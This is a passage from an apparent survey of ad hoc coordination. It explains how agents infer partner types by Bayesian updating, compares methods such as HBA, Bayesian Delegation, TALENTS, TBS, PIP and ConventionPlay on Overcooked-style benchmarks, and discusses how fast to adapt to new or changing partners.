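Here θ is a type, h is the history of the partner's actions a₁ to aₜ, and π_θ(a) is the probability that a partner of type θ would take action a at that point. With two types, the logarithm of the odds is easier to work with because it turns multiplication into addition. The log-odds of A rise by 0.98 each time the partner takes the action and fall by 1.25 each time it does something else. A value of 0 means the types are equally likely.

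### A partner who fits neither type

Now suppose the partner takes the action with probability 0.55. Neither type describes this partner, but the agent can only divide its belief between the two. The average change in the log-odds per observation is

0.55 · 0.981 − 0.45 · 1.253 = −0.024

After 200 observations, the expected log-odds are −4.86, which corresponds to a 99.2% probability of type B. B ends up more probable than A because its predictions for this partner are slightly less wrong.

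The standard deviation of the log-odds after 200 observations is about 15.7, more than three times the average, so a few actions either way can change which partner type looks more likely.

| Times the partner took the action, out of 200 | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 112 | 40% | 60% |
| 115 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The agent ends up assigning at least 99% probability to B in about 53% of runs and to A in about 26%. So a high probability for one type shows only that it fits better than the others on the list.

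The agent's predictions also get worse with experience. When it assigns equal probability to the two types, it predicts the action with probability 0.55, which is exactly right for this partner. Once it assigns all the probability to one type, it predicts the action with probability 0.30 or 0.80, depending on the type.

Adding a vague type to the set helps a great deal. Suppose the agent also considers a type C that takes the action half the time, and gives all three types the same prior. Seeing the action 11 times in the first 20 observations then raises the probability of C to 89%. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) avoids the problem in its experiments by assuming that the partner's true type is always in the set, but nobody can assume this about people.

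### From beliefs to actions

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy set out a general version of the explicit design in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015). They call it Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), after John Harsanyi's theory of games between players of unknown types and Richard Bellman's equation for planning ahead. The designer supplies the types, each of which is a complete policy for the partner. In simplified form, HBA gives each of the agent's possible actions a the value

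V(a | h) = Σ P(θ | h) · Σ π_θ(b | h) · Q(a, b, h)

The first sum runs over the types and the second over the partner's possible actions b. Q(a, b, h) is the expected total reward if the agent does a, the partner does b, and the agent keeps choosing actions by the same rule.

HBA therefore weighs every type by its probability, whereas a simpler agent acts as if the most probable type were certain. The difference matters when a mistake can lose many points. In Lewis's game with the 26-point loss, suppose an agent is 80% sure that its partner is of a type that takes the first option. If it acts on the most probable type, it takes the first option, for an expected −2.8 points. If it averages over both types, it takes the second option, for an expected 0.2 points.

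When they have several teammates, agents of this kind usually treat each teammate's type as independent of the others', an assumption that *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) calls prevalent in this line of work. Independence reduces the calculation, since with five types and three teammates the agent can keep three lists of five probabilities instead of one list covering 125 combinations. But it also rules out partial pooling, because seeing one teammate keep to the right no longer gives the agent evidence that the next one will.

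PLASTIC, by Samuel Barrett, Avi Rosenfeld, Sarit Kraus and Peter Stone, takes its types from teammates the agent has worked with before. One version learns a model of how each earlier team behaves and plans with a mixture of these models. The other learns a policy for working with each earlier team and reuses the policy for the team the new one most resembles. Both versions limit how much probability a type can lose after one wrong prediction, so a single surprise never rules a type out.

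### Inferring who is doing what

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) develops Bayesian Delegation, in which each hypothesis is an allocation of cooks to sub-tasks rather than a description of a partner's lasting habits. If two cooks have a tomato and a lettuce to chop, there are four allocations: each cook takes a different vegetable (two ways), or both work on the same one (two ways).

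The agent starts with a higher probability for allocations that the cooks can complete quickly, and rules out sub-tasks that nobody can start yet. It then works backwards from movements to intentions, which the researchers call inverse planning:

P(action | sub-task) ∝ exp(β · Q(action, sub-task))

Q measures how useful the action is for finishing the sub-task, and β plays the same role as in Boltzmann rationality. Suppose a cook can step left or right. A left step is worth one unit more than a right step for reaching the tomato and one unit less for reaching the lettuce. With β = 1, each left step multiplies the odds that the cook is heading for the tomato rather than the lettuce by about 2.7.

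The agent acts on the most probable allocation of sub-tasks. If the cooks have different sub-tasks, the agent predicts the other cook's route and plans around it. If they share a sub-task, it plans as if it controlled both cooks, then carries out its own part of the plan. This lets two agents pass a tomato across a counter without agreeing to do so beforehand.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with four simpler agents over nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table gives the average number of time steps needed, out of a maximum of 100.

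| Agent | With a copy of itself | With the other four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Updates, but starts with equal probabilities | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| Starts with the same beliefs, but never updates | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 62.5 |
| Ignores what the partner is doing | 71.1 | 63.4 |

When agents are paired with copies of themselves, the starting beliefs save about 15 steps and the updates only about two. With other partners, the first three agents' averages are too close to tell apart, since each has a standard error of about 0.8. The last two agents can't plan a joint effort, so most of the benefit comes from considering that the cooks might share a sub-task. In the pairwise comparison, the agent that starts with equal probabilities needed 49.8 steps with a copy of itself but 36.6 with a Bayesian Delegation agent, so one well-informed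 partner can be enough.

The researchers also asked 45 people to watch two agents in six scenes and judge, as each scene unfolded, which sub-task each agent was working on. Bayesian Delegation matched the average judgements better than any other agent did. This is evidence about how people read others' intentions, but the participants only watched and didn't have to coordinate with anybody.

Bayesian Delegation gets its prior from the task, so it, like Laidlaw and Dragan's model, can't predict which of two equally good routes a cook will take. Wang and colleagues expect larger groups and longer collaborations to also need norms and conventions.

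### Finding the types in recorded play

Designers can also let a program discover the types. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents TALENTS, a method that starts with recorded games between simulated agents. Like GAMMA, it learns to represent styles of play as vectors and to generate partners from them. It then groups the vectors into clusters, and each cluster becomes a partner type. During training, the agent plays with partners generated from one cluster at a time and is told which cluster they come from. For each cluster, it learns adjustments that make some of its actions more likely and others less likely.

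With a new partner, the agent has to work out the cluster for itself. It gives each of the K clusters a weight of 1/K and updates the weights after every action:

w̃_c ∝ w_c · exp(η · log P(action | cluster c))

new w_c = (1 − α) · w̃_c + α ÷ K

With η = 1 and α = 0, this is Bayes' rule. A positive α redistributes a little weight among all the clusters, so no cluster's weight can fall to zero. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without this redistribution kept its belief about the first partner and scored lower in the second half.

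The table compares TALENTS with GAMMA and with a single best response to the whole population. It gives average scores with 12 new partners, each with its own preferences about kitchen work. The training partners came either from Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) or from a population with the same kind of preferences as the test partners.

| Kitchen | TALENTS, FCP | Best response, FCP | TALENTS, preferences | Best response, preferences |
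|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 710 | 427 | 842 | 470 |
| Hallway | 636 | 366 | 643 | 454 |
| Ring | 596 | 289 | 648 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 34 | 56 | 57 | 79 |

TALENTS has a clear lead in the first two kitchens. In Ring, training with more suitable partners brought the single best response almost level with TALENTS, which suggests that the choice of training partners can matter as much as explicit inference. In Forced Coordination, where each cook has a fixed part of the job, the best response did better. The researchers think TALENTS spent too much of its training there with partners who rarely delivered anything. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with an earlier version of TALENTS, and all four differences between the best and second-best agents were statistically significant.

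TALENTS claims that an agent paired with an entirely new kind of partner will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it knows. But the guarantee it cites limits errors in predicting the partner's actions and doesn't directly limit lost reward. Such a guarantee can be weak when the partner fits neither A nor B, because an agent that settles on B predicts about as well as the best type on its list but still expects 30% where the true figure is 55%.

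Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, cluster partners by how well they work together. The similarity of partners A and B is their cross-play score divided by their self-play score:

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] ÷ [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

The subscripts mark the two players' roles. The similarity is 1 for two robots that both swerve right and 0 for a robot that swerves right and one that swerves left. The types therefore correspond to conventions more directly than in TALENTS, which might separate two partners who behave differently but are equally easy to work with.

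The TBS method trains a separate best response for each cluster of partners. It also trains networks to predict the partner's next intention from a list of 44, such as picking up an onion from the pile. One network learns from all partners, and each of the others learns from a single cluster. During play, the agent finds the cluster network whose predictions have stayed closest to the general network's and uses the best response for that cluster. Until it has some history, it picks a best response at random.

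In Overcooked, TBS equalled or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. It also had a higher average score than a method that uses Bayes' rule to choose among specialists, even though that method more often took the same action as the agent that had trained with the test partner. A possible reason is that a few actions matter far more than the rest.

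### Adapting without a list of types

As with partner populations, a recurrent network trained with a mixture of partners in effect uses that mixture as its prior. Suppose a designer trains one to predict how likely a partner is to take a particular action in the next round, using 100,000 partners, half of type A and half of type B. The network is never told which type it is facing. About 36,500 of the partners will take the action in both of the first two rounds, and about 26,950 of those will take it again in the third. Training penalises inaccurate predictions, so after seeing the action twice, the network does best to predict a 26,950 ÷ 36,500, or 74%, chance of seeing it again.

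An explicit agent arrives at the same figure. It is 88% sure of type A after two actions, so it predicts

0.877 · 0.8 + 0.123 · 0.3 = 0.74

The network can do this without storing the whole history. In this example, it needs only a single number, which rises by 0.98 whenever the partner takes the action and falls by 1.25 whenever it doesn't.

Researchers call this memory-based meta-learning, because training slowly changes the network's weights until it can learn quickly through its memory. Pedro Ortega and colleagues gave the general argument in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues tested it in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using small prediction and gambling problems with known Bayesian solutions. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian solutions, and the internal states of each could be approximately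 reproduced from those of the other.

Sriraman and colleagues use recurrent networks in ConventionPlay. They changed the networks' prior by picking a convention at random and then a training partner who follows it, so conventions that training seldom produces appeared as often as common ones. The designer of an agent with an explicit partner model can change the prior by entering new numbers.

The equivalence with Bayes' rule holds only for histories that resemble the training data. A partner who takes the action 110 times in 200 is more than seven standard deviations from what either A or B would produce, so such a record essentially never appears in the training data of a network trained with those two types. The explicit agent will give a wrong answer that a designer can calculate in advance, whereas training does not determine what the network will do.

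Training may also converge on a policy that hardly uses its memory. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a 16-round game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob gains a point for guessing the number, loses one for a wrong guess, and gets 0 for passing. He learns the number after each round. Each Alice has her own code, one of 24 possible.

If all codes are equally likely, a Bob who remembers nothing does best by always passing, which scores 0 in total. A Bob who learns the code can pass the first time he sees each of three letters, infer the fourth, and score in the other 13 rounds. To do this, he must first learn to connect a letter in one round with a number revealed several rounds earlier. In the experiment, a single best response did as well as TBS when it trained with a few Alices, but fell behind as their number grew. Ni and colleagues conclude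 that it had settled on one compromise policy for all of them.

### Adding a belief to a recurrent network

The two designs can also be combined. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave a recurrent agent a second memory used only to predict the partner. Their method, PIP, has no list of partner types. They designed it for kitchens where an agent sees only its immediate surroundings and often loses sight of the other cook.

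The second memory learns to predict where the partner is now and will be up to 20 steps later, what the partner will do in the next few steps, and which actions it tends to take over the longer term. During training, the simulator supplies the correct answers. The agent's action network receives the contents of this memory and a measure of uncertainty about the partner's location, and it learns from reward how to use them. The reward cannot change the memory, which is trained only on prediction.

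The scores below come from a kitchen with an open layout and 12 new partners. Yang and colleagues also improved how they generated training partners, so the table shows the effect of the second memory with and without that improvement.

| Agent | Ordinary training partners | Improved training partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network alone | 163 | 182 |
| With location and behaviour predictions | 183 | 249 |

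The predictions added 67 points with the improved partners. They added only 20 with the ordinary partners, which could be due to chance given standard errors of 11 and 12. The gain may have been smaller because the ordinary partners were too alike for the agent to learn much by telling them apart.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the agent benefited just from a larger network or from the extra training signal. A recurrent network of about the same size as PIP's scored 146. A network that learned both predictions and actions in a shared memory scored 89, far below the plain network's 163. These versions used the ordinary training partners, so their scores should be compared with 183, not 249. Learning to predict the partner helped when it had its own memory, but hurt when it competed with learning to act. However, the shared version predicted slightly different things, so the separation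 may not explain the whole difference.

When the researchers blocked the second memory's messages during play, the agent's choices changed most shortly after the partner went out of sight. Scores fell most with the partners who were hidden most often. The agent therefore seems to use its beliefs when they should be useful.

### Comparing the designs

None of these experiments isolates the effect of explicit inference. TALENTS and the single best response it is compared with differ in their training partners as well as in their use of types, and TBS trains several policies while the method it is compared with trains one. Beating a best response that has no memory would also be little evidence about recurrent agents. PIP has the closest comparison, because both versions have a recurrent action network and can train with the same partners, but the version with beliefs also learns from the simulator's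 labels. A fair test would train both designs with the same partners, labels and computing time, and include test partners unlike any in training.

The designs need different kinds of information. HBA and Bayesian Delegation can work without recorded games, but someone has to supply the types or sub-tasks. TALENTS needs recordings that cover the strategies it will meet, and its designers acknowledge that it generalises only to partners who resemble the recorded ones. Training PIP requires its partners' true positions and next actions, which are easy to get in a simulator but may be hard to get in a real kitchen. A purely implicit agent can learn from reward alone, but it has to learn from that reward that partners differ and that telling them apart is worthwhile.

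One advantage of explicitly inferring a partner's type is that the agent can check how well even its best type predicts an unfamiliar partner, but these systems don't do this. In the example with A and B, an agent that has settled on B expects about 60 actions in 200 but sees 110. That discrepancy could prompt it to add a type, ask a question or fall back on a cautious policy. The weights in TALENTS always add up to 1, so the weights alone can't show that every cluster fits badly.

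When an agent models its partner explicitly, its beliefs can help a designer understand its mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that a designer can review what a Bayesian Delegation agent believed before each action. For example, a record that the agent thought its partner was chopping the lettuce explains why it went for the tomato. A 90% weight on the third cluster in TALENTS is much less informative until someone has examined how partners in that cluster behave. For a purely recurrent agent, a designer has to use the agent's behaviour or tests on its internal states to infer what it has learned about a partner.

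Explicit planning can require a lot of computation. With n cooks and m sub-tasks that any of them could do, Bayesian Delegation has mⁿ allocations to consider, or 64 for three cooks and four sub-tasks. The learned systems do most of their computation beforehand, in training. TALENTS took four to six hours to train its model of partners and about 24 hours to train the agent, on a server with five graphics processors. PIP roughly doubled the computation of its action network, but the time for a batch of 64 decisions rose only from 1.1 to 2.1 milliseconds.

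### Inference and choice in people

Hawkins and colleagues' model also separates a speaker's beliefs about her partner's vocabulary from her choice of words. If long descriptions suddenly took much more effort, she would say less without relearning that vocabulary.

Lewis's game shows the benefit of an explicit partner model. Suppose the penalty for a mismatch falls from 26 points to 2. An agent that is 80% sure its partner will take the first option should now take it too, because the required confidence has fallen from 90% to 50%. An agent with an explicit model only has to redo the calculation. A recurrent agent trained with the old penalty would keep choosing the safe option, and its memory may not distinguish 60% confidence from 80%, since the best choice under that penalty was the same for both.

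The experiments with people support this division only as a description of their behavior. A mind that calculates probabilities would show partial pooling, but so might a recurrent network trained on many small communities. The model specifies which expectations should follow from which experiences, not how the brain arrives at them, so it is not a reason to give an agent an explicit list of types.

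It does point to a gap that the explicit agents share with most implicit ones. TALENTS starts with the same weights for every new partner, TBS begins with a random choice, and Bayesian Delegation derives its starting beliefs from the kitchen. None of them carries anything over from one partner to the next. People's behaviour suggests that they don't use this no-pooling strategy. An agent with a list of types can easily fix this by basing its starting weights on earlier partners. If TALENTS had three clusters and six of its first eight partners had clearly belonged to one of them, CHAI's formula for strangers, with one imaginary partner per cluster, would give that cluster a starting weight of 7/11, or 0.64, for the ninth partner instead of 0.33.

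## How fast to adapt to a new partner

An agent that starts with a sensible expectation of its partner still has to decide how much to revise it after the first few observations. If it revises too much, it will mistake accidents for habits, and if it revises too little, it will keep treating an unusual partner like everyone else. The right speed depends on how much partners differ from one another and how consistent each one is.

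### The weight of one partner's behaviour

Suppose a kitchen robot has to predict how long a cook takes to plate a dish. The average across all cooks is m seconds. Each cook has her own average, θ, and these personal averages have variance T around m. A cook also varies from dish to dish, with variance S around her own average. After watching her plate n dishes in an average of ȳ seconds, the robot can estimate θ as

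m + w · (ȳ − m)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the robot ignores the cook in front of it, and at 1 it ignores all the others. The expected squared error of the estimate is

(1 − w)² · T + w² · S ÷ n

The first term is the cost of underrating real differences between cooks. The second is the cost of reading too much into chance variation. The total is smallest when (1 − w) · T = w · S ÷ n, which gives

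w = nT ÷ (nT + S)

Bayes' rule leads to the same weight if both kinds of variation follow normal distributions. The table shows the weight for S = 4.

| Observations of this partner | Partners differ a lot (T = 4) | Partners differ little (T = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The weight reaches one half after S ÷ T observations, which is one in the first kitchen and 16 in the second. If cooks average 10 seconds and a new cook takes 14 on her first dish, the robot should estimate her average at 12 seconds in the first kitchen and 10.2 in the second.

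A weight that is too high or too low can greatly increase a robot's error. Where cooks differ little, a robot that uses a weight of 0.50 has an expected squared error of 1.06 after one observation, compared with 0.24 for the right weight. It would do better to ignore the observation, which would give an error of 0.25. Where cooks differ a lot, a robot that uses 0.06 has an error of 3.56 instead of 2.00.

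Conventions are often a choice between separate options, such as left and right, but the same two considerations apply. An agent should give a partner's first move more weight if the community is divided over which option to use, and less if people often make mistakes.

### From one partner to the next

The agent also has to decide how much its experience with one partner should change its expectations of strangers. In the Dirichlet model of a word with two meanings, the concentration λ sets this second speed. If the agent starts with no preference between the meanings and then learns for certain that its first partner uses the first one, it should expect a stranger to use it with probability

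(λ ÷ 2 + 1) ÷ (λ + 1)

This is also the probability the agent assigns, before it has met anyone, to two random members of the community sharing a meaning. An agent with a low λ therefore expects a community to be nearly unanimous but doesn't yet know on which meaning, like a traveller who hasn't seen which side of the road people drive on. An agent with a high λ expects an even mixture of meanings, so it learns little about one person's usage from another's.

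In the last column of the table, five partners have all used the word with the first meaning, and then a sixth uses it once for the other object. As in the earlier examples, each person uses the word with their own meaning nine times in ten.

| λ | Stranger shares the meaning, after one partner | After five partners who agree | Sixth partner shares it, after one contrary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
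| 2 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

An agent with a λ of 0.2 treats the contrary use as a slip, while one with a λ of 20 concludes that this partner probably uses the other meaning. An agent that generalises quickly across partners will therefore be slower to accept that a later partner is different.

Hawkins and colleagues kept λ fixed, so their agents could not learn it. In the version where words have numerical strengths, they set both the variance of the community's value and the variance between partners to 1. An agent that knew its first partner's value exactly would move its expectation for a stranger halfway towards that value.

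Beliefs about a community can be more precise than beliefs about its members. For example, a robot might watch 25 cooks plate one dish each, where the variance between cooks' averages and the variance among a single cook's dishes are both 4. Its estimate of the community's average then has a variance of (4 + 4) ÷ 25, or 0.32, while its estimate of any one cook's average still has a variance of about 2.

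### How listeners adjust to talkers

People face a similar problem when they hear a new voice, because talkers pronounce the same sound differently. In *Robust Speech Perception* (2015), Dave Kleinschmidt and Florian Jaeger modelled listeners as Bayesians who start from what they know about other talkers and revise it for the current one. Such listeners should learn a sound separately for each talker when it varies a lot between talkers, and apply what they have learned to new talkers when it varies little.

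Experiments by Tanya Kraljic and Arthur Samuel fit this prediction. Participants got used to a talker who pronounced certain consonants ambiguously. Their adjustment applied only to that talker when the consonants were "s" and "sh", which vary considerably between talkers, but it carried over to other voices when the consonants were "d" and "t", which vary less.

People seem to adapt to different features at different speeds, even within a single conversation. An agent might need a high T for how fast people work and a low one for which side they pass on. But the evidence comes from listening, where the talker doesn't have to adjust in return.

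### Learning how much partners vary

An agent can estimate S and T from its own records. S is the average variance within each partner's behaviour. The variance between the partners' averages is larger than T, because each average also contains some chance variation:

variance of the averages = T + S ÷ n

Suppose the robot has watched each cook plate ten dishes and S is 4. If the cooks' averages have a variance of 4.4, T is 4.4 − 0.4, or 4. If they have a variance of 0.65, T is 0.25. The robot needs to see at least some cooks plate more than one dish, because otherwise it can't separate S from T.

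An agent needs many partners to estimate T well. With five cooks and a true T of 4, the standard error of the estimate is about 3.1, so the robot could easily mistake cooks who differ for cooks who are alike. With 50 cooks, the standard error is about 0.9. Watching the same five cooks for longer hardly improves the estimate. A newly deployed agent should therefore start with an estimate of T from the designer's data and revise it slowly.

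An agent can learn λ by comparing many words or many communities. Suppose it starts by giving λ values of 0.2, 2 and 20 equal probability, then hears five people use a new word. All five will agree on its meaning 83% of the time if λ is 0.2, 33% if it is 2, and 9% if it is 20. If all five agree on each of three words, the probability that λ is 0.2 rises from 33% to 94%. When the agent then hears one person use a fourth word, it expects a stranger to share the meaning with probability 0.90, compared with 0.70 if it had not heard the first three words.

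The agent has learned from the other three words how far it can trust one person's usage as a guide to everyone else's, though it has learned nothing about the fourth word itself. A recurrent network could learn to do the same if the designer trained it on sequences of partners from the same community and let it keep its memory when the partner changed.

### Adapting through further training

Another way to adapt is to continue training with each new partner. Hadi Nekoei and colleagues explored this in Hanabi, starting with *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (2021). They trained a learner with a series of partners and tested how well it played with new partners and whether it had forgotten how to play with earlier ones. Forgetting is a risk because training with each partner changes the same network weights. A model that keeps a separate belief for each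 partner avoids this risk.

In *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023), Nekoei and colleagues measured how fast agents adapt to new partners. Agents designed for zero-shot coordination did poorly with partners trained by other methods and needed millions of interactions to adjust to them. In most cases, simple independent learners adapted as fast as agents trained with off-belief learning. An agent's score in its first game with strangers is therefore a poor predictor of how fast it will improve.

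Millions of interactions are far too many when the partner is a person. Later research on Hanabi has mostly tried to make adaptation less necessary. R3D2 (from *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*) and the high-entropy agents of Forkel and colleagues play well from the first move with copies trained in separate runs. Those results don't show how quickly an agent could learn the conventions of a community it has not trained for.

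### Partners who change

The formula for w assumes that a partner's habits stay the same, so every observation counts equally however old it is. CHAI can instead discount older rounds:

log P(Dₖ | φₖ) = Σ β^τ · log P(the round τ rounds ago | φₖ)

Here φₖ is the partner's lexicon, Dₖ is the record of rounds with that partner, and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.8, the latest round has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, and the one before that 0.64. These weights never add up to more than 1 ÷ (1 − β), which is 5 when β = 0.8, so the agent never has more than five rounds' worth of evidence.

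This formula comes from the version that Hawkins and colleagues published in *Psychological Review*, which raises each probability to the power β^τ. The preprint instead multiplies each probability by β^τ. After three rounds, that would multiply the likelihood of every lexicon by 1 × 0.8 × 0.64, or 0.512. Dividing by the total cancels this shared factor, so the discount would have no effect.

Suppose a partner uses a word in its first meaning for ten rounds and then switches to the second. Without a discount, an agent that assumes people follow their own meaning nine times in ten needs 11 contrary rounds before it considers the second meaning more likely. With β = 0.8, it needs three.

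Discounting past evidence also makes an agent less sure about partners who don't change. If people follow their own meaning only six times in ten, each use multiplies the odds by 1.5. A discount of 0.8 limits the combined multiplier to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so an agent that starts with even odds can never be more than 88% sure. In the robot's kitchen, the highest possible weight on one cook's behaviour falls from 1 to 0.83 when T is 4, and to 0.24 when T is 0.25.

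The best β depends on how quickly partners change. Suppose a cook's average drifts a little after every dish and S is 4. If we ignore the community's average, the best β is 0.8 when the drift has a variance of 0.2 per dish. When the variance is 0.01, the best β is about 0.95, which keeps about 20 observations' worth of evidence.

Hawkins and colleagues found that discounting older rounds can be useful even when neither partner has changed its mind. In their simulations, pairs that forgot nothing improved quickly but levelled off short of perfect coordination, because early misunderstandings continued to count. Pairs that forgot too fast could let the latest round override everything they had established. The researchers acknowledge that a single discount does not distinguish working memory from long-term memory. The discount also depends on the number of rounds that have passed, regardless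 of the time between them.

### When both sides adapt

Early misunderstandings are a particular problem when both partners are learning. Suppose a speaker says "niwa" to mean the circle, but the listener picks the square. When he finds out what she meant, he concludes that she uses "niwa" for the circle. She sees his choice and concludes that he understands the word as the square. Both inferences are reasonable, but they are based on slightly different data. The next time she wants the circle, she may choose a different word to suit him, while he now expects "niwa", so they may fail again.

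In the simulations, pairs that started with such an error usually recovered, and their later choices determined which convention they settled on. Hawkins and colleagues mention that one role sometimes requires more adapting, for instance because the partners differ in status or ability. A rule such as "the listener adapts" would prevent the confusion, but partners who have just met may not have one.

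Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, trace the difficulty to the assumption in many learning rules that a partner's behaviour is fixed. A player who predicts her partner's next move from his past moves makes this assumption, even though she knows he is learning too. If she allows for his learning, almost any choice becomes reasonable. For example, two players who have chosen different sides can both keep their choices forever, because each expects the other to switch next time.

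They can also keep switching sides together, like the two people in the corridor. If each player switches with probability p after a mismatch, the chance that they match in the next round is

2 · p · (1 − p)

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies the best way to play repeated coordination games when the players want the same thing but have no established way of telling their roles or options apart. Players in the same position must then follow the same strategy, so they can't decide in advance that one will stay and the other will switch. When two players with two options fail to match, they will match in the next round only if exactly one of them switches. The chance of this is 0 if both always switch or both always stay, and it is highest, at one half, when each tosses a coin to decide. Their best strategy is therefore to choose at random until they happen to match,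 and then use that match as a precedent.

The next table applies this to the five-round game of left and right. Half the people start on each side, and everyone repeats a choice that has worked.

| Agent | People who never change | People who switch after a failure | People who choose at random after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Switches after each failure | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
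| Chooses at random until a match | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Choosing at random is never the best response to predictable people, but it guarantees about 4 points with each of the three kinds of people. The other two agents average 3.5 points if half the people never change and the other half switch after each failure.

A mismatch can also help the players tell apart options that they couldn't distinguish before. If they choose different options out of three in the first round, exactly one option remains untried, and both can choose it in the next round. With ten options, each player can toss a coin to decide between her own last choice and her partner's. They then have a one in two chance of matching, compared with one in ten if they choose at random among all the options again.

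Goyal and Janssen object that even following precedent depends on a shared understanding, because after a match, alternating between the two options is as good a plan as repeating the same one. Treutlein and colleagues later found this tie between equally good plans in Other-Play. Goyal and Janssen conclude that some conventions must already exist for others to emerge through learning. This is less of an obstacle with people, who usually take a success as a reason to repeat what they did, and an agent can start with a prior that they will.

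Real partners may also face switching costs, or fail for reasons unrelated to their choices. *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, by Ballard and Boosey, proposes a model for such cases in which players stay with their current choice while they are optimistic that it is compatible with their partner's. Otherwise they randomise, and they switch more often when they are more pessimistic or when switching costs are lower. Similarly, a kitchen robot could ignore one collision with a cook who has always kept right, but start to vary its own side after several.

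### When to lead and when to follow

So far, we have assumed that partners do equally well whichever convention they share. If one convention works better than the rest, an agent may benefit from holding out for it, provided its partner is willing to change.

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016), Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a person's willingness to adapt as the probability that they will switch to the robot's way of doing a task after the two have disagreed. The robot estimates this probability from the person's reactions. It guides adaptable people towards the better strategy and gives way to the others, partly to keep their trust.

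Suppose half of people switch with probability 0.7 after each disagreement and the other half with probability 0.1. If a person doesn't switch after the first disagreement, the probability that she is in the first group falls from 50% to 25%. If she doesn't switch after the second either, it falls to 10%.

Whether an agent should hold out for a better convention also depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose the partner's convention earns 1 point per round, a better one earns 2, and finding out whether the partner will switch takes four rounds that earn nothing. If 20 rounds remain and the partner will switch with probability q, trying the better convention earns 16 · (1 + q) points on average, which is more than the 20 points from following at once only if q is above 25%. With eight rounds left, trying can't earn more than following, even if the partner is certain to switch.

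ConventionPlay trains an agent with both fixed and adaptive partners so that it learns to make this judgement without a formula. Sriraman and colleagues group 30 or 40 self-play agents into conventions according to how well they score with one another. They then train each adaptive partner as a best response to agents from at least two of the conventions but never all of them. Because each adaptive partner can follow only some conventions, the final agent has to find out which ones. It tries a valuable convention first, then gives way if the partner doesn't respond.

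The experiments tested the method in three tasks. In the first, two players choose among eight actions for 20 rounds and have to match. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they build an object together by one of five manufacturing routes and have to take turns holding it and preparing the next tool. The table gives average scores on a scale of 0 to 100 when every convention has a different value. An average of 100 is out of reach because many partners can't follow the most valuable convention.

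| Task and partner | Fictitious Co-Play | K-level reasoning, five levels | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fixed partners | 37.4 | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Matching, adaptive partners | 24.0 | 25.7 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks, fixed partners | 56.5 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks, adaptive partners | 53.7 | 53.1 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay, fixed partners | 38.9 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay, adaptive partners | 14.5 | 3.3 | 53.7 |

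When a fixed partner always played the least valuable action in the matching game, ConventionPlay took three to six rounds to switch to that action, while most other agents took one to three. Compared with the two methods in the table, waiting longer lowered its average score with fixed partners by less than a point and roughly doubled its score with adaptive ones. In that game, the CoMeDi agent came much closer to ConventionPlay's score with adaptive partners, at 48.1 points, but scored only 29.0 with fixed ones.

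The low scores in Task-Relay come from a deadlock in which each player waits for the other to commit to a route. An agent that has only learned to follow gets stuck this way unless its partner leads. The deadlock can happen even when neither player would gain by holding out. When all five routes had the same value, the k-level agents scored 87.6 with fixed partners and 8.6 with adaptive ones.

These comparisons somewhat favour ConventionPlay, because the researchers built the adaptive test partners by the same procedure as its training partners. However, the pattern was similar with hand-written partners that none of the agents had met in training. The results in Task-Relay also depended on how the method grouped agents into conventions, since an alternative grouping scored only 32.4 with adaptive partners. With fixed partners, ConventionPlay scored about seven points less than the best alternative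 when some or all routes had equal value, a larger loss than the up to 5% that Sriraman and colleagues report.

All of these partners were simulated, and their willingness to switch stayed the same throughout an episode. In a further test, Sriraman and colleagues let partners adapt for a limited number of rounds before committing to their latest action. ConventionPlay's advantage grew with the length of this period, so an agent that tries to lead should do so early. An agent could learn from one partner to the next how early people settle into a habit and how many of them would follow an agent at all, though ConventionPlay's agent does not.

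## From reference games to tasks that unfold over time

Most of the evidence that people combine population-level and partner-specific beliefs comes from reference games, where learning about a partner is unusually easy. The table compares reference games with the two tasks that machine-learning researchers use most.

| | Reference game | Hanabi | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a player find out what the partner meant? | Yes, after every round | No, only how the move turned out | No |
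| Who acts when? | The speaker, then the listener | Players take turns, but choose whether to hint, play or discard | Both act at every step |
| What else does a message do? | Nothing | A hint uses up a token, and plays and discards also carry information | Every informative move changes the kitchen |
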